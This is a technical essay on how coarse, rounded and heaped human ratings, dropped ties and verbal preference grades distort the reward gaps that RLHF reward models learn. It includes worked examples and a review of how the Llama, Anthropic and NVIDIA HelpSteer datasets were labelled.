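# How coarse and heaped human ratings distort preference data for reward modeling

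## From human judgements to a reward model: what is collected and what is kept

Reward modeling turns people's judgements of an AI system's answers into a single number, and the system is then trained further to raise that number. Developers of chat assistants use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. Suppose an annotator reads a question and two answers, finds A a little clearer than B, and clicks "slightly better". In several prominent projects, the training file stores only "A wins". It would store the same thing if B had recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine and the annotator had clicked "much better".

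### What the number is for

This step is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step needs far more answers scored than people could read, so the reward model does the scoring in place of annotators. RLHF uses human judgements because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

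Developers also use the scores to filter answers. For its Llama 3 models, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

A reward model is a language model with one layer changed. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's previous generation of models, describes replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Training requires pairs of answers, but the trained model can score a single answer.

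### Ratings and comparisons

An absolute rating is a score for one response by itself. In Lambert's example of a five-point scale, 1 means the answer is incorrect or unhelpful, and 5 means it is correct, clear and notably helpful. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat window are an absolute rating with two steps. In a graded comparison, the rater says which of two responses is better and by how much, such as "slightly better" in the opening example.

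Developers can train a reward model on absolute ratings directly, by having it predict the score and penalizing the squared error. They can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and direct comparisons on the same pairs of answers. In their early experiments, reward models trained on comparisons computed from ratings were relatively weak. They suspect that people scoring answers individually apply different expectations from people picking a winner. Lambert reports that most projects now train on comparisons and treat ratings as side information.

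### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn a number from "A wins", one needs an assumption that links numbers to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a judge prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the reward gap, and nothing else counts: adding 10 to both rewards leaves every prediction as it was. A gap of 0 means an even chance. A gap of 1.1 means about a 75% chance that a judge prefers A, a gap of 2.2 about 90%, and a gap of 4.6 about 99%.

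Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the model gives a pair a gap of 1.1 in favor of A, the loss is 0.29 when the recorded label is "A wins" and 1.39 when it is "B wins". If many annotators judge this pair and three quarters of them choose A, the average loss is 0.56 at a gap of 1.1, compared with 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 0.66 at a gap of 2.2, so training settles near 1.1. In general, the gap that minimizes the average loss when a share $p$ of annotators choose A is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For three quarters, that is $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

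With binary labels, the size of the reward gap comes from how often annotators disagree. Disagreement is a sensible measure of preference strength when weak preferences are also contested, but some weak preferences are unanimous. All ten annotators may find A slightly better than B because B contains a clumsy sentence, and all ten may find another answer much better than its rival because the rival contains a dangerous error. Both pairs are recorded as ten wins to none. The loss pushes both gaps upwards without limit, and the labels for these pairs contain no information that would make the second gap larger. A real reward model does not fit each pair separately, so it may still learn the difference from other comparisons.

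Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose giving the words a numerical meaning. In their suggested guideline for annotators, "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that response. Under that definition, the click in the opening example sets a target reward gap of 1.1, whereas storing it as "A wins" trains the model to make the gap as large as it can.

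There is some evidence that reward gaps can be read as probabilities. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this at Anthropic by grouping pairs by predicted gap and counting how often annotators chose the higher-scoring answer. Reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons followed the formula closely, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. However, the data included only comparisons in which the annotator expressed more than the weakest available preference. A predicted 75% therefore applied to pairs with fairly clear preferences, and the probability for an arbitrary pair may well be closer to even.

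### Forms of coarsening

We can imagine that each rating reflects a latent quality, the unrounded value the rater would assign to a response if the scale had unlimited steps. Nobody observes this value, and the dataset contains only a coarsened version of it. Coarsening is any process that records only a set containing the true value. For example, when someone gives their age as 34, we learn only that they have lived between 34 and 35 years.

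Rounding is orderly because it applies the same rule to every value. A kitchen scale that shows whole grams displays 21 for anything between 20.5 and 21.5, whether it is weighing flour or sugar. Interval censoring means knowing only that a value lies between two bounds. A patient who tested negative in March and positive in June was infected at some point in between, and a tax form with income brackets likewise records only the range an income falls in.

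Heaping is messier because it mixes exact answers with rounded ones, and the number alone doesn't show which is which. When commuters are asked how long their journey takes, for example, their answers pile up on 30 and 45 minutes. Some who say 30 have timed it, while others mean anything from 25 to 35. On a 100-point rating scale, the multiples of ten would be the obvious places to look for heaping.

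A verbal scale adds a further complication because its categories have no stated bounds. One person calls a bath hot at 38 degrees and another at 41. A threshold is the latent value at which a rater moves from one category to the next. Let $d$ be the latent quality of A minus that of B, and suppose a rater calls A "slightly better" up to a threshold $t_1$, "better" up to $t_2$, and "much better" beyond that. A click on "slightly better" means that $0 < d \le t_1$, where $t_1$ is that rater's own unstated threshold. The label "A wins" means only that $d > 0$.

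### What known projects collected and kept

Researchers have usually asked for more than a bare choice. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) cites six AI projects from 2017 to 2024 that collected feedback on scales of 3 to 19 points. The table covers three of the best-documented cases (Anthropic's and the two Llama generations) and NVIDIA's two preference datasets, the second of which comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

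| Project | What annotators could choose | What the developers dropped | What the reward model received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 (Bai and colleagues) | Eight points, no tie | Pairs with the weakest preference | A winner; all pairs count equally |
| Llama 2, 2023 (*Llama 2*) | A winner, then one of four strengths | No strength level | A winner, plus a margin that depends on the strength |
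| Llama 3, 2024 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | A winner, then one of four strengths | "Slightly better" and "marginally better" | A winner; the top two strengths merged |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Six ordered options, or "neither response is valid" | Wide disagreements and averages that round to zero | A winner and a strength from 1 to 3 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 (Wang and colleagues) | The same | The same | The same, with the strength as a weight |

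Lambert describes Anthropic's scale as having eight points, which amounts to four strengths of preference on either side. The two-part question in the Llama projects offered the same options. The three teams collected nearly the same kind of ratings but turned them into three different training sets.

Anthropic removed the weakest level and merged the other three. Llama 2's developers kept all four, in a collection of more than 1.4 million comparisons. They converted each comparison to a winner and a loser, and required a larger reward gap for pairs with a stronger preference. They also measured how often the finished reward model agreed with the annotators at each level. On the helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model picked the annotators' choice in 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better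 / unsure". The labels evidently carry information, since agreement fell with each weaker level, but at the weakest level the model did little better than chance.

Those figures help explain why a developer would discard the weak levels. Llama 3's developers trained only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better", and treated the two levels as equivalent. They also removed the margin, because its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew. The annotator's judgement in the opening example would have been excluded from this reward model's training data. Liu and colleagues object that the procedure wastes paid annotation work. They distinguish between discarding pairs, which loses samples, and merging levels, which loses information about the samples that remain.

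Discarding the weakest pairs also removes much of the training set's direct evidence that some reward differences are small. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if judges really do split about 55 to 45 on these pairs, the split is evidence of a reward gap of about 0.2. Such pairs look like noise when the aim is to pick the better response, but they help estimate the size of the gap.

Annotators for NVIDIA's datasets chose among six ordered options, because the team left out "equally good" to discourage fence-sitting. The datasets are often described as having seven levels, from −3 to 3, but the zero comes only from averaging and rounding the votes. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team averaged the three most similar answers and rounded to the nearest whole number. They excluded pairs on which those three answers lay more than two steps apart. A zero can therefore arise only when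 all three retained votes say "slightly better" but do not all favor the same response. Two votes for A and one for B, for example, average to a third of a point, which rounds to zero. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of the pairs ended up at zero, and the team kept them out of training as low-confidence cases, which left 7,118 pairs. HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 pairs including the zeros, which were also not used to train the reward models.

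Even the projects that took the most care to preserve preference strength rounded the ratings again after annotation, then removed the pairs nearest the middle of the scale.

### How much of this continues in 2026

The table describes past practice. Even its newest dataset uses answers from models that were popular in August 2024, and there is little public information about current practice. Wang and colleagues observed in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, although these companies had the strongest language models to do the job instead. This shows that human annotation still had value in 2025, but not how much of it consisted of comparisons, or on what scale.

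Lambert's textbook, in its version of November 29, 2026, states that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. No open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer series remains the largest recent release of human preferences for training models. One human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Yet several NVIDIA models still use a mixture of the two, and Lambert reports that companies widely regard human data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse.

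The large developers probably still collect human comparisons, but as a smaller and more expensive share of their data, perhaps concentrated on difficult cases. Nobody outside these companies can say whether they still reduce each comparison to a winner and a loser.

### Where the information goes missing

The scale itself loses some of the information. When two answers both deserve roughly a 3 out of 5, their ratings can't show the difference between them. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with identical helpfulness ratings, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens. That figure probably overstates the hidden detail, because the annotators had to choose a side. Three people choosing "slightly better" at random would all agree a quarter of the time. With five people, at least three votes would always match, and the averaging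 keeps the three most similar. Still, a good part of the 45.5% likely reflects real differences that cannot be recovered from the ratings.

A second loss comes from differences in how raters use the scale. Two people can hold the same view of a pair and click different options because their thresholds differ, or because one of them avoids the ends of the scale. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw agreement between annotators was 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Selecting the three most similar votes for each pair and removing the pairs with the widest splits raised it to 0.843. We can't tell from this increase whether the disagreement that was removed came from different thresholds or from different opinions about the answers, and only the first is a measurement error. Separating the two requires repeated judgements from the same raters or a statistical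 model of how they answer.

The third loss happens when developers convert annotators' ratings into training labels, such as when they merge "slightly better" with "much better" or discard near-ties. It is the only one of the three losses that a developer can completely undo, provided the original ratings still exist. For instance, NVIDIA published the HelpSteer3 pairs whose ratings averaged to zero, so anyone can add them back.

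Experiments do not always separate these losses. Kagrecha and colleagues asked thirty-nine people to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an eleven-point scale, then derived the binary and five-point versions from those answers. This design measures the loss from conversion, but it doesn't show how the same people would have answered if they had been given only two options.

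## How rounding and heaping change what a reward model learns

If a thousand people round their opinion of an answer to the nearest whole number, their average can be almost exactly right or wrong by nearly half a step. This depends mostly on how much they disagree, and more disagreement usually makes the average more accurate. Rounding does lasting damage in narrower circumstances, such as when opinions fall beyond the ends of the scale or when people round some answers differently from others. Converting the scores into pairwise preferences adds further distortions. Unsourced numbers here are calculations on invented examples, not measurements of annotators.

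### Why disagreement cancels rounding

Given enough data, a reward model trained on absolute ratings with squared error scores each response at its average rounded rating, because the average minimizes squared error. Rounding therefore biases the score by the difference between that average and the response's average latent quality.

Suppose the latent quality of a response is 3.4 and raters record whole numbers. If every rater perceives exactly 3.4, every rater records 3, and even a million ratings average 3. If the raters' perceptions are instead spread evenly between 2.9 and 3.9, the 40% who perceive more than 3.5 record a 4, the other 60% record a 3, and the average is 3.4. *Quantized Compressive Sensing with RIP Matrices* (2018) proves that noise spread evenly over exactly one rounding step cancels the rounding error on average, whatever the true value is. Engineers deliberately add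 such noise, called dither, to their instruments.

Human disagreement is more likely to be bell-shaped, in which case the cancellation is only approximate. The error from rounding one perception follows a sawtooth. It is zero at a whole number, falls to minus half a step just below the midpoint, and jumps to plus half a step just above it. A sawtooth is a sum of sine waves, and the largest of these has a height of $d/\pi$, where $d$ is the step of the scale. When perceptions vary, some land on the peaks of the wave and others in the troughs, so much of the error cancels. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$, the error that remains in the average is at most about

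$$\frac{d}{\pi}\, e^{-2\pi^2 s^2/d^2}$$

That is 0.14 of a step when $s$ is 0.2 of a step, and 0.002 of a step when $s$ is half a step. The smaller waves in the sawtooth shrink even faster as $s$ grows, so they matter only when the noise is very low.

The expression comes from substituting normal noise into an exact step of a proof in Ushakov and Ushakov's *Statistical Analysis of Rounded Data* (2018). Their bound covers many kinds of noise and is much looser, at 0.33 of a rounding step for $s = 0.2d$. They suspect that it can be improved for normal noise. Janson's *Rounding of Continuous Random Variables and Oscillatory Asymptotics* gives exact formulas with the same kind of periodic error.

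Ushakov and Ushakov also ran simulations with a true value of 0.4, rounding each observation to a whole number. Without noise, the average was off by 0.4. With a noise level of 0.2, the error was 0.094 for a hundred observations and 0.091 for a million, so ten thousand times as much data barely reduced it. Doubling the noise to 0.4 reduced the error to 0.008 in the larger samples. Beyond a certain point, more noise increases the error in small samples again.

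In *Estimation from Quantized Gaussian Measurements*, a paper motivated by laser range-finding, Rapp, Dawson and Goyal (2018) offer a rule of thumb for where that point lies. They found that adding known noise to a measurement before rounding and subtracting it afterwards stops helping once the instrument's natural noise exceeds about a third of a step. At that noise level, the formula above gives a rounding error below 0.04 of a step.

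Annotators probably disagree by more than that. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), raters' agreement on five-point helpfulness scores was initially 0.465 by quadratic-weighted kappa, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that raters have in common. If the scores had a standard deviation of about one step, the part of the variation that raters don't share would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 steps. Rounding in the middle of the scale would then have a negligible effect on the average score.

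Cleaning the data can bring back some of the rounding error. HelpSteer2 collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three that agreed most, which raised agreement to 0.706. If the five ratings are 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, their average is 3.4, but the three most similar ratings are all 3. The filter no doubt removes careless ratings too, so it may well be worth using. Rounding the average to a whole number is harder to justify. For three raters with noise of half a step, it raises the largest possible error from 0.002 to about 0.04 of a step. The increase is small, but a developer can avoid it by keeping the decimals.

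When raters are very consistent, their average ratings keep responses in the right order but lose almost all the detail. With noise of 0.1 of a step, responses of quality 3.0 and 3.2 receive average ratings of 3.000 and 3.001, a difference too small to detect in any realistic dataset.

### What disagreement cannot cancel

The cancellation requires a category on either side of the true value, and at the top of the scale there is none above. Suppose that a good answer has a latent quality of 5, an excellent one has 6, and the scale ends at 5. With noise of half a step, their average ratings are 4.84 and 5.00, so a difference of one step shrinks to 0.16. With noise of a full step, the averages are 4.62 and 4.93, and the difference is 0.31. More noise helps here too, but only because more people mistakenly give the good answer a 4 or less. Adding raters would make the estimate of the compressed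 difference more precise but would not restore the full step.

These figures also show that answers near the top of the scale are scored unfairly low when they are hard to judge. If two answers both have a quality of 5, but the rating noise is half a step for the easier one and a full step for the harder one, their average scores are 4.84 and 4.62. Because 5 is the highest rating, raters' mistakes can only lower the score, so the harder answer may even rank below one that is slightly worse.

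Graded comparisons also have a ceiling. An annotator who has used "much better" for an answer that avoids a serious factual mistake has no stronger rating for one that avoids recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine.

Rounding in a favored direction does little harm if all raters do it all the time. Raters who always round down lower every average by half a step, so the reward gaps stay the same. Similarly, ages in completed years are about half a year too low on average, but the difference in average age between two towns is still about right.

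Rounding can distort what a reward model learns when its direction depends on the answer. Suppose raters give confident answers the benefit of the doubt and round their scores up to the next whole point, but round hesitant answers down. If noise spreads the unrounded scores evenly between whole points, confident answers score on average half a point too high and hesitant ones half a point too low. A confident answer then scores on average a point higher than an equally good hesitant one, and the reward model learns that confidence is worth a point. *Symmetric and Asymmetric Rounding* (Schneeweiss, Komlos and Ahmad, 2006) notes that rounded data typically bias estimates of regression coefficients. A reward model is a far larger regression, and it can easily learn a coefficient on confident wording.

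Raters also differ in how coarsely they round. If their perceptions of a response have a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale, rounding to tens shifts the average rating by at most 0.02 points, because the noise is half a step. Rounding to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 can shift it by up to 3.6 points, because the same noise is only a fifth of a step. If 40% of raters round this coarsely and the rest don't round at all, the error can reach about 1.4 points. A reward model would still rank the responses correctly as long as the mixture of raters is the same for every response.

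Rounding can reverse a ranking when raters round one answer more coarsely than another. Suppose an easy answer has a latent quality of 59 and raters score it exactly, while an answer containing a long technical argument has a latent quality of 60 and raters round its score to a multiple of 25. About 31% of them record 75 for the technical answer and 69% record 50, for an average of 57.7. The better answer gets the lower average, and collecting more ratings only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

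Statisticians know this problem from surveys. In *Exposure Effects on Count Outcomes with Observational Data*, Shook-Sa, Hudgens and colleagues (2023) used reports of how many cigarettes women with HIV or at risk of it smoked each day. The reported numbers heaped at multiples of ten. Shook-Sa and colleagues distinguish heaping that is unrelated to the true number from what they call informative heaping, where, for example, heavy smokers round more often than light smokers. Statisticians can correct for either kind, but only with a model of who rounds and when.

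Raters are unlikely to be equally precise about a recipe and a legal analysis. Heaping in AI feedback is therefore likely to be informative, because rounding would depend on the difficulty of the task, as it depends on how heavily respondents smoke in the survey.

### Turning rounded ratings into pairs

So far the reward model has been averaging scores. Some projects instead turn the ratings into comparisons by subtracting one score from the other.

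Raters who round to the nearest ten score responses of quality 74 and 78 as 70 and 80, a gap of 10, but score responses of quality 70 and 74 both as 70, a tie. The true difference is 4 points in both cases. If pairs that differ by 4 points are spread evenly across the scale, 40% of them straddle a rounding boundary and show a gap of 10, while the other 60% show a tie. The average recorded gap is 4 points, which is correct, even though the recorded gap for each pair is wrong.

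Developers can therefore still recover the size of the difference by fitting the recorded gaps with squared error. They lose it if they store only winners and drop ties, because the better response wins every remaining pair, whether the original difference was 4 points or 2.

Counting each tie as half a win preserves more information about the size of a difference, because smaller differences produce more ties. For a difference of 4 points, the better response wins 40% of the time and ties the other 60%, which gives it a win rate of 70% and a reward gap of 0.85. For a difference of 2 points, the win rate is 60% and the gap is 0.41.

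Rounding also makes labels of preference strength less precise. To study disagreement among annotators, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) converts HelpSteer2 scores into graded comparisons, treating a difference of 1 as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. After rounding, a recorded difference of 1 can come from any latent difference between 0 and 2 steps. A pair with a latent difference of 1.5 steps would be labeled a slight preference half the time and a significant one the other half.

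Direct comparisons of the same responses provide a rough check on preferences inferred by subtracting ratings. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that 58.0% of slight preferences came with a one-point difference in helpfulness scores, and 93.4% of strong preferences came with a difference of three or four points. Subtraction identifies strong preferences well but slight ones poorly. These figures may overstate the agreement, since the annotators scored both responses just before comparing them and may have wanted to be consistent.

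A rater who rounds every score by the same rule can create false ties but can't reverse the order of two responses. Heaping can reverse it when a rater rounds only some scores. For example, if the rater scores one response exactly, at 72, and rounds a better one from 74 to 70, the worse response wins. *Diverging Preferences* classifies 24% of the HelpSteer2 examples as genuine splits, in which annotators favored different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Uniform rounding of a shared opinion can't produce these splits, so they must come from different opinions, ordinary noise or inconsistent rounding.

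A tie on a coarse scale is also weak evidence that two responses are equally good. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had language models score responses from 1 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, so they could compare the most likely score with the probability-weighted average of all nine. Using the most likely score, the small model Llama-3.1-8B gave ties on 35% of the pairs in a standard benchmark. On those tied pairs, the averages favored the correct response 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human raters' ties may lose a similar amount of detail, but raters do not report the probabilities needed to recover it.

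### What a tie is worth

Suppose annotators may declare a tie, and for one pair 30% prefer A, 60% see a tie and 10% prefer B. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining votes and the reward gap is 1.10. If each tie instead counts as half a win for each response, A's share is 60% and the gap is 0.41, just over a third as large.

Whether either treatment is correct depends on which response the undecided 60% would have chosen if pressed. The annotators were never asked this.

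| How the undecided would split | Share for A | Reward gap | Matching treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 60% | 0.41 | Count ties as half |
| About 60 to 40 for A | 66% | 0.67 | Rao–Kupper model |
| 75 to 25 for A, like the decided voters | 75% | 1.10 | Drop ties, as the Davidson model permits |

The two named models both extend Bradley–Terry, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) traces them to different ideas about what a tie is. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that judges cannot perceive differences below some threshold $\eta$. In their model, A wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta - \eta)$ and B with probability $\sigma(-\Delta - \eta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. Setting these to 30% and 10% gives $\Delta = 0.67$ and $\eta = 1.52$. Davidson (1970) assumed instead that the ratio of A's wins to B's wins depends only on the strengths of the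 two responses. Here the ratio is 3 to 1, so $\Delta = \ln 3 = 1.10$. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) points out that, under this assumption, the outcomes that are not ties follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Dropping ties therefore discards data but does not inflate the estimated reward gap.

Counting ties as half can also make gaps too small. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) proved that a Bradley–Terry model underestimates the gap if the Rao–Kupper model is true and undecided people choose at random when forced to pick. In the example, it would learn a gap of 0.41 instead of 0.67. The result also applies to projects that offer no tie option, because a random forced choice has the same effect on average as splitting the tie. They had no human-labeled data with ties and used language models to supply the ties, so their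 experiments can't show which assumption describes human annotators.

I lean toward the middle row of the table, but a developer can easily settle the question by asking a sample of the undecided annotators to choose anyway.

Half-counting ties is common in rankings of chatbots, where users vote on pairs of answers. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes this practice and the alternatives. Half-counting is reasonable when only the ranking matters. If every competitor meets every other equally often, the Davidson model gives the same ranking as a points table with two points for a win and one for a tie.

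Reward modeling also uses the sizes of the gaps, and the treatment of ties can change which of two gaps is larger. Take a second pair on which 60% prefer A, 10% see a tie and 30% prefer B. Dropping ties gives it a gap of 0.69, smaller than the first pair's 1.10. Counting ties as half gives it a gap of 0.62, larger than the first pair's 0.41. Most raters see a tie in the first pair and few prefer B, while more raters prefer each response in the second, so the developer's rule for ties determines which pair has the larger gap in the reward model.

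Discarding close pairs may still be worthwhile. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored the pairs in Anthropic's dataset with an initial reward model and kept those with large score gaps. They argue that a single binary label approximates a preference probability well when it is near 100% but poorly when it is near 50%. To check that the gaps track agreement, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times for more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, and for less than 40% in the fifth with the smallest. They report that models trained on the filtered data did better despite having fewer pairs to learn from.

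That is good evidence about picking winners with a limited dataset, but it doesn't show that the gaps were more accurate. Using many pairs averages out the errors in single labels but not the effect of leaving out close pairs. One of their measures, the accuracy that a model's own gaps predict, can also rise simply because the gaps grow.

### Putting numbers on words

Some developers avoid having to count each verbal grade as a win or a tie by converting it into a soft label, a training target between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that one response is preferred. The loss is smallest when the model's predicted probability equals the average soft label. If developers assign 0.75 to "slightly better" but only 60% of people would actually prefer that response, the model learns a reward gap of 1.10 instead of 0.41. The chosen label value inflates the gap, as dropping ties did in the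 earlier example.

The probabilities assigned to preference levels are largely guesses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as an example for four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better", and calls such assignments arbitrary. These values correspond to reward gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so choosing them makes the gap for the strongest preference almost five times the gap for the weakest.

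Llama 2's margins raise a similar problem. One version required an extra gap of 3, 2, 1 or 0 between the two responses' rewards, depending on the grade. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair and both sides say "slightly better", which carries a margin of 1. The gap that minimizes the loss is then 0.73, compared with 0.41 without the margin. Multiplying the loss by the preference strength, as NVIDIA did, would leave the gap at 0.41 because both sides receive the same weight. The weighting would shift the gap if the majority felt more strongly than the minority.

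In their soft-label method, Liu and colleagues, who proposed defining "slightly better" as preferred by 75% of the population, explicitly assume that the average label for a pair equals the true share of people who prefer the first response. If 80% prefer A, for example, annotators with three options would satisfy this assumption by choosing A 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time. Under this assumption, coarse and fine scales lead to the same reward model given unlimited data, but the fine scale needs less data. The assumption fails if the words are assigned the wrong percentages. Telling annotators which percentage a word stands for may help, but then they have to guess how other people would vote, which is a different task from judging the answer.

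Assigning a number to each rating can still be better than assigning none, even if the number is wrong, because targets of 0.75 and 0.95 distinguish a unanimous "slightly better" from a unanimous "much better", which binary labels cannot do.

### Harmless and harmful distortions

Lost precision is the mildest kind of distortion. Rounding within the scale by the same rule for every response hides small differences, but combining ratings from several raters recovers most of them because raters naturally disagree. If the raters agree too closely for this to work, a finer scale would help, since more ratings on the old one would mostly repeat the same number.

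Dropped ties, miscoded words and ceilings change the scale of the rewards. Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the rewards. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so any transformation that preserves the order is acceptable. They are right when the developer uses the rewards to choose the best of 30 sampled answers.

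This argument is less convincing for reinforcement learning, where the optimizer weighs reward against a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty and $\Delta$ the reward of A minus the reward of B. The ideal trained model multiplies the original odds of producing A rather than B by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 0.41 multiplies those odds by about 1.5, and a gap of 1.10 multiplies them by about 3. If all gaps are too large by the same factor, raising $\beta$ by that factor corrects them. But no single value of $\beta$ can correct a reward model that exaggerates the gaps due to clumsy sentences and shrinks the gaps due to dangerous errors.

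Consistent misuse of the scale is easier to repair than uneven misuse. Afsharrad and colleagues let their model learn the thresholds between grades instead of fixing them in advance. When they shifted some or all of the labels by one level, the average score on a benchmark stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. The benchmark only counts how often the model picks the correct winner, so the result shows that the model still ranked responses correctly but doesn't show whether it preserved the sizes of the gaps between them.

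Errors that change the order in which the model ranks responses are the serious ones, because adjusting the training settings can't fix them and more data makes the model more confident in the wrong ranking. This happens when the rounding, or the noise near the top of the scale, depends on the response. A rater who rounds every score to the nearest ten is therefore less of a problem than one who rounds only when an answer is hard to check.

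## What coarse ratings, comparisons and magnitudes can reveal in principle

Even unlimited labels from careful annotators might not answer some questions, such as whether correcting a medicine dose matters more than correcting a spelling mistake. Four theoretical results help establish what labels can reveal. They seem to conflict when quoted without their assumptions: finer scales always help, comparisons are better than ratings, comparisons are not enough, and average ratings can put two answers in the wrong order. As in the previous section, numbers without a source are calculations on invented examples.

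### Finer labels from unbiased annotators

The case for finer labels depends on the previous section's assumption that labels are right on average. Liu and colleagues formalize this as the assumption that an annotator's label $Z$, a number between 0 and 1, averages $p$, the share of the population that prefers response A.

With binary labels, this is the usual assumption that a randomly chosen person picks A with probability $p$. With more options, it is an assumption about how people use those options. If a tie counts as 0.5 and a win for A as 1, the earlier split of 40% ties and 60% wins satisfies the assumption for $p = 0.8$, because $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.8$.

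Deterministic rounding breaks the assumption. Since 0.8 is closer to 1 than to 0.5, annotators who all round to the nearest option always report 1. The loss then pushes the reward gap up without limit instead of letting it settle at 1.39. For a similar pair with $p = 0.7$, the same annotators always report a tie, and the gap settles at 0 instead of 0.85. Adding annotators who round the same way doesn't correct either gap.

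Annotators can satisfy the assumption without choosing labels at random. Suppose they all perceive the same value, 0.8, but their thresholds between "tie" and "A is better" are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. The 60% whose thresholds are below 0.8 choose A and the rest choose a tie, as the assumption requires. If everyone's threshold is 0.75 instead, they all choose A and the labels are biased.

Liu and colleagues defend the assumption with Francis Galton's report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. However, the entrants could name any weight. If the entry cards had offered only 1,000 and 1,500 pounds, the average would have depended on how many guesses fell above 1,250, and it could have been inaccurate even though the crowd judged the ox well.

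If the assumption holds, finer labels are less noisy. For $p = 0.8$, binary labels have a variance of 0.16, compared with 0.06 for the three-option labels above. A developer estimating $p$ for this pair would need about 2.7 binary labels to match the precision of one three-option label.

Liu and colleagues extend this advantage to whole reward models through the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a set of models can fit pure noise. Flip a coin for each pair in the dataset and write down $+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. Then look for the model whose losses best match the coins, with high losses on heads and low losses on tails. Any match is an accident, so a set of models that can match many different sequences of coin flips can also fit accidents in the labels. With $\varepsilon_i$ for the coin flips, $\ell$ for the loss and $\Delta_i$ for the reward gap that a model gives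 to pair $i$, the complexity is

$$R_n = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\text{models}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\, \ell(Z_i, \Delta_i)\right]$$

By a standard bound, with high probability, a model's loss on new data exceeds its training loss by at most $2R_n$ plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows.

A small example has two pairs with $p = 0.8$ and two candidate models. One model gives A a reward gap of 1 in both pairs, and the other gives it a gap of −1. The complexity is 0.25 with binary labels, 0.21 with the three options and 0.15 if every label is exactly 0.8.

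Finer labels never increase the complexity, which follows from Jensen's inequality. The loss is linear in the label, so for any fixed coin flips the best match is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. One can turn a fine label into a coarse one by adding randomness that leaves its average unchanged, for instance by replacing each 0.5 with 0 or 1 with equal probability. Such randomness can't lower the average of a convex function, so it can't lower the complexity.

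A scale with more options is not necessarily "finer" in the theorem's technical sense. The theorem guarantees that any unbiased scale is at least as good as binary labels, and that exact probabilities are at least as good as any scale. If annotators use only the two ends of a five-option scale, their labels can be unbiased but contain no more information than binary labels, so a three-option scale on which annotators report ties would be better.

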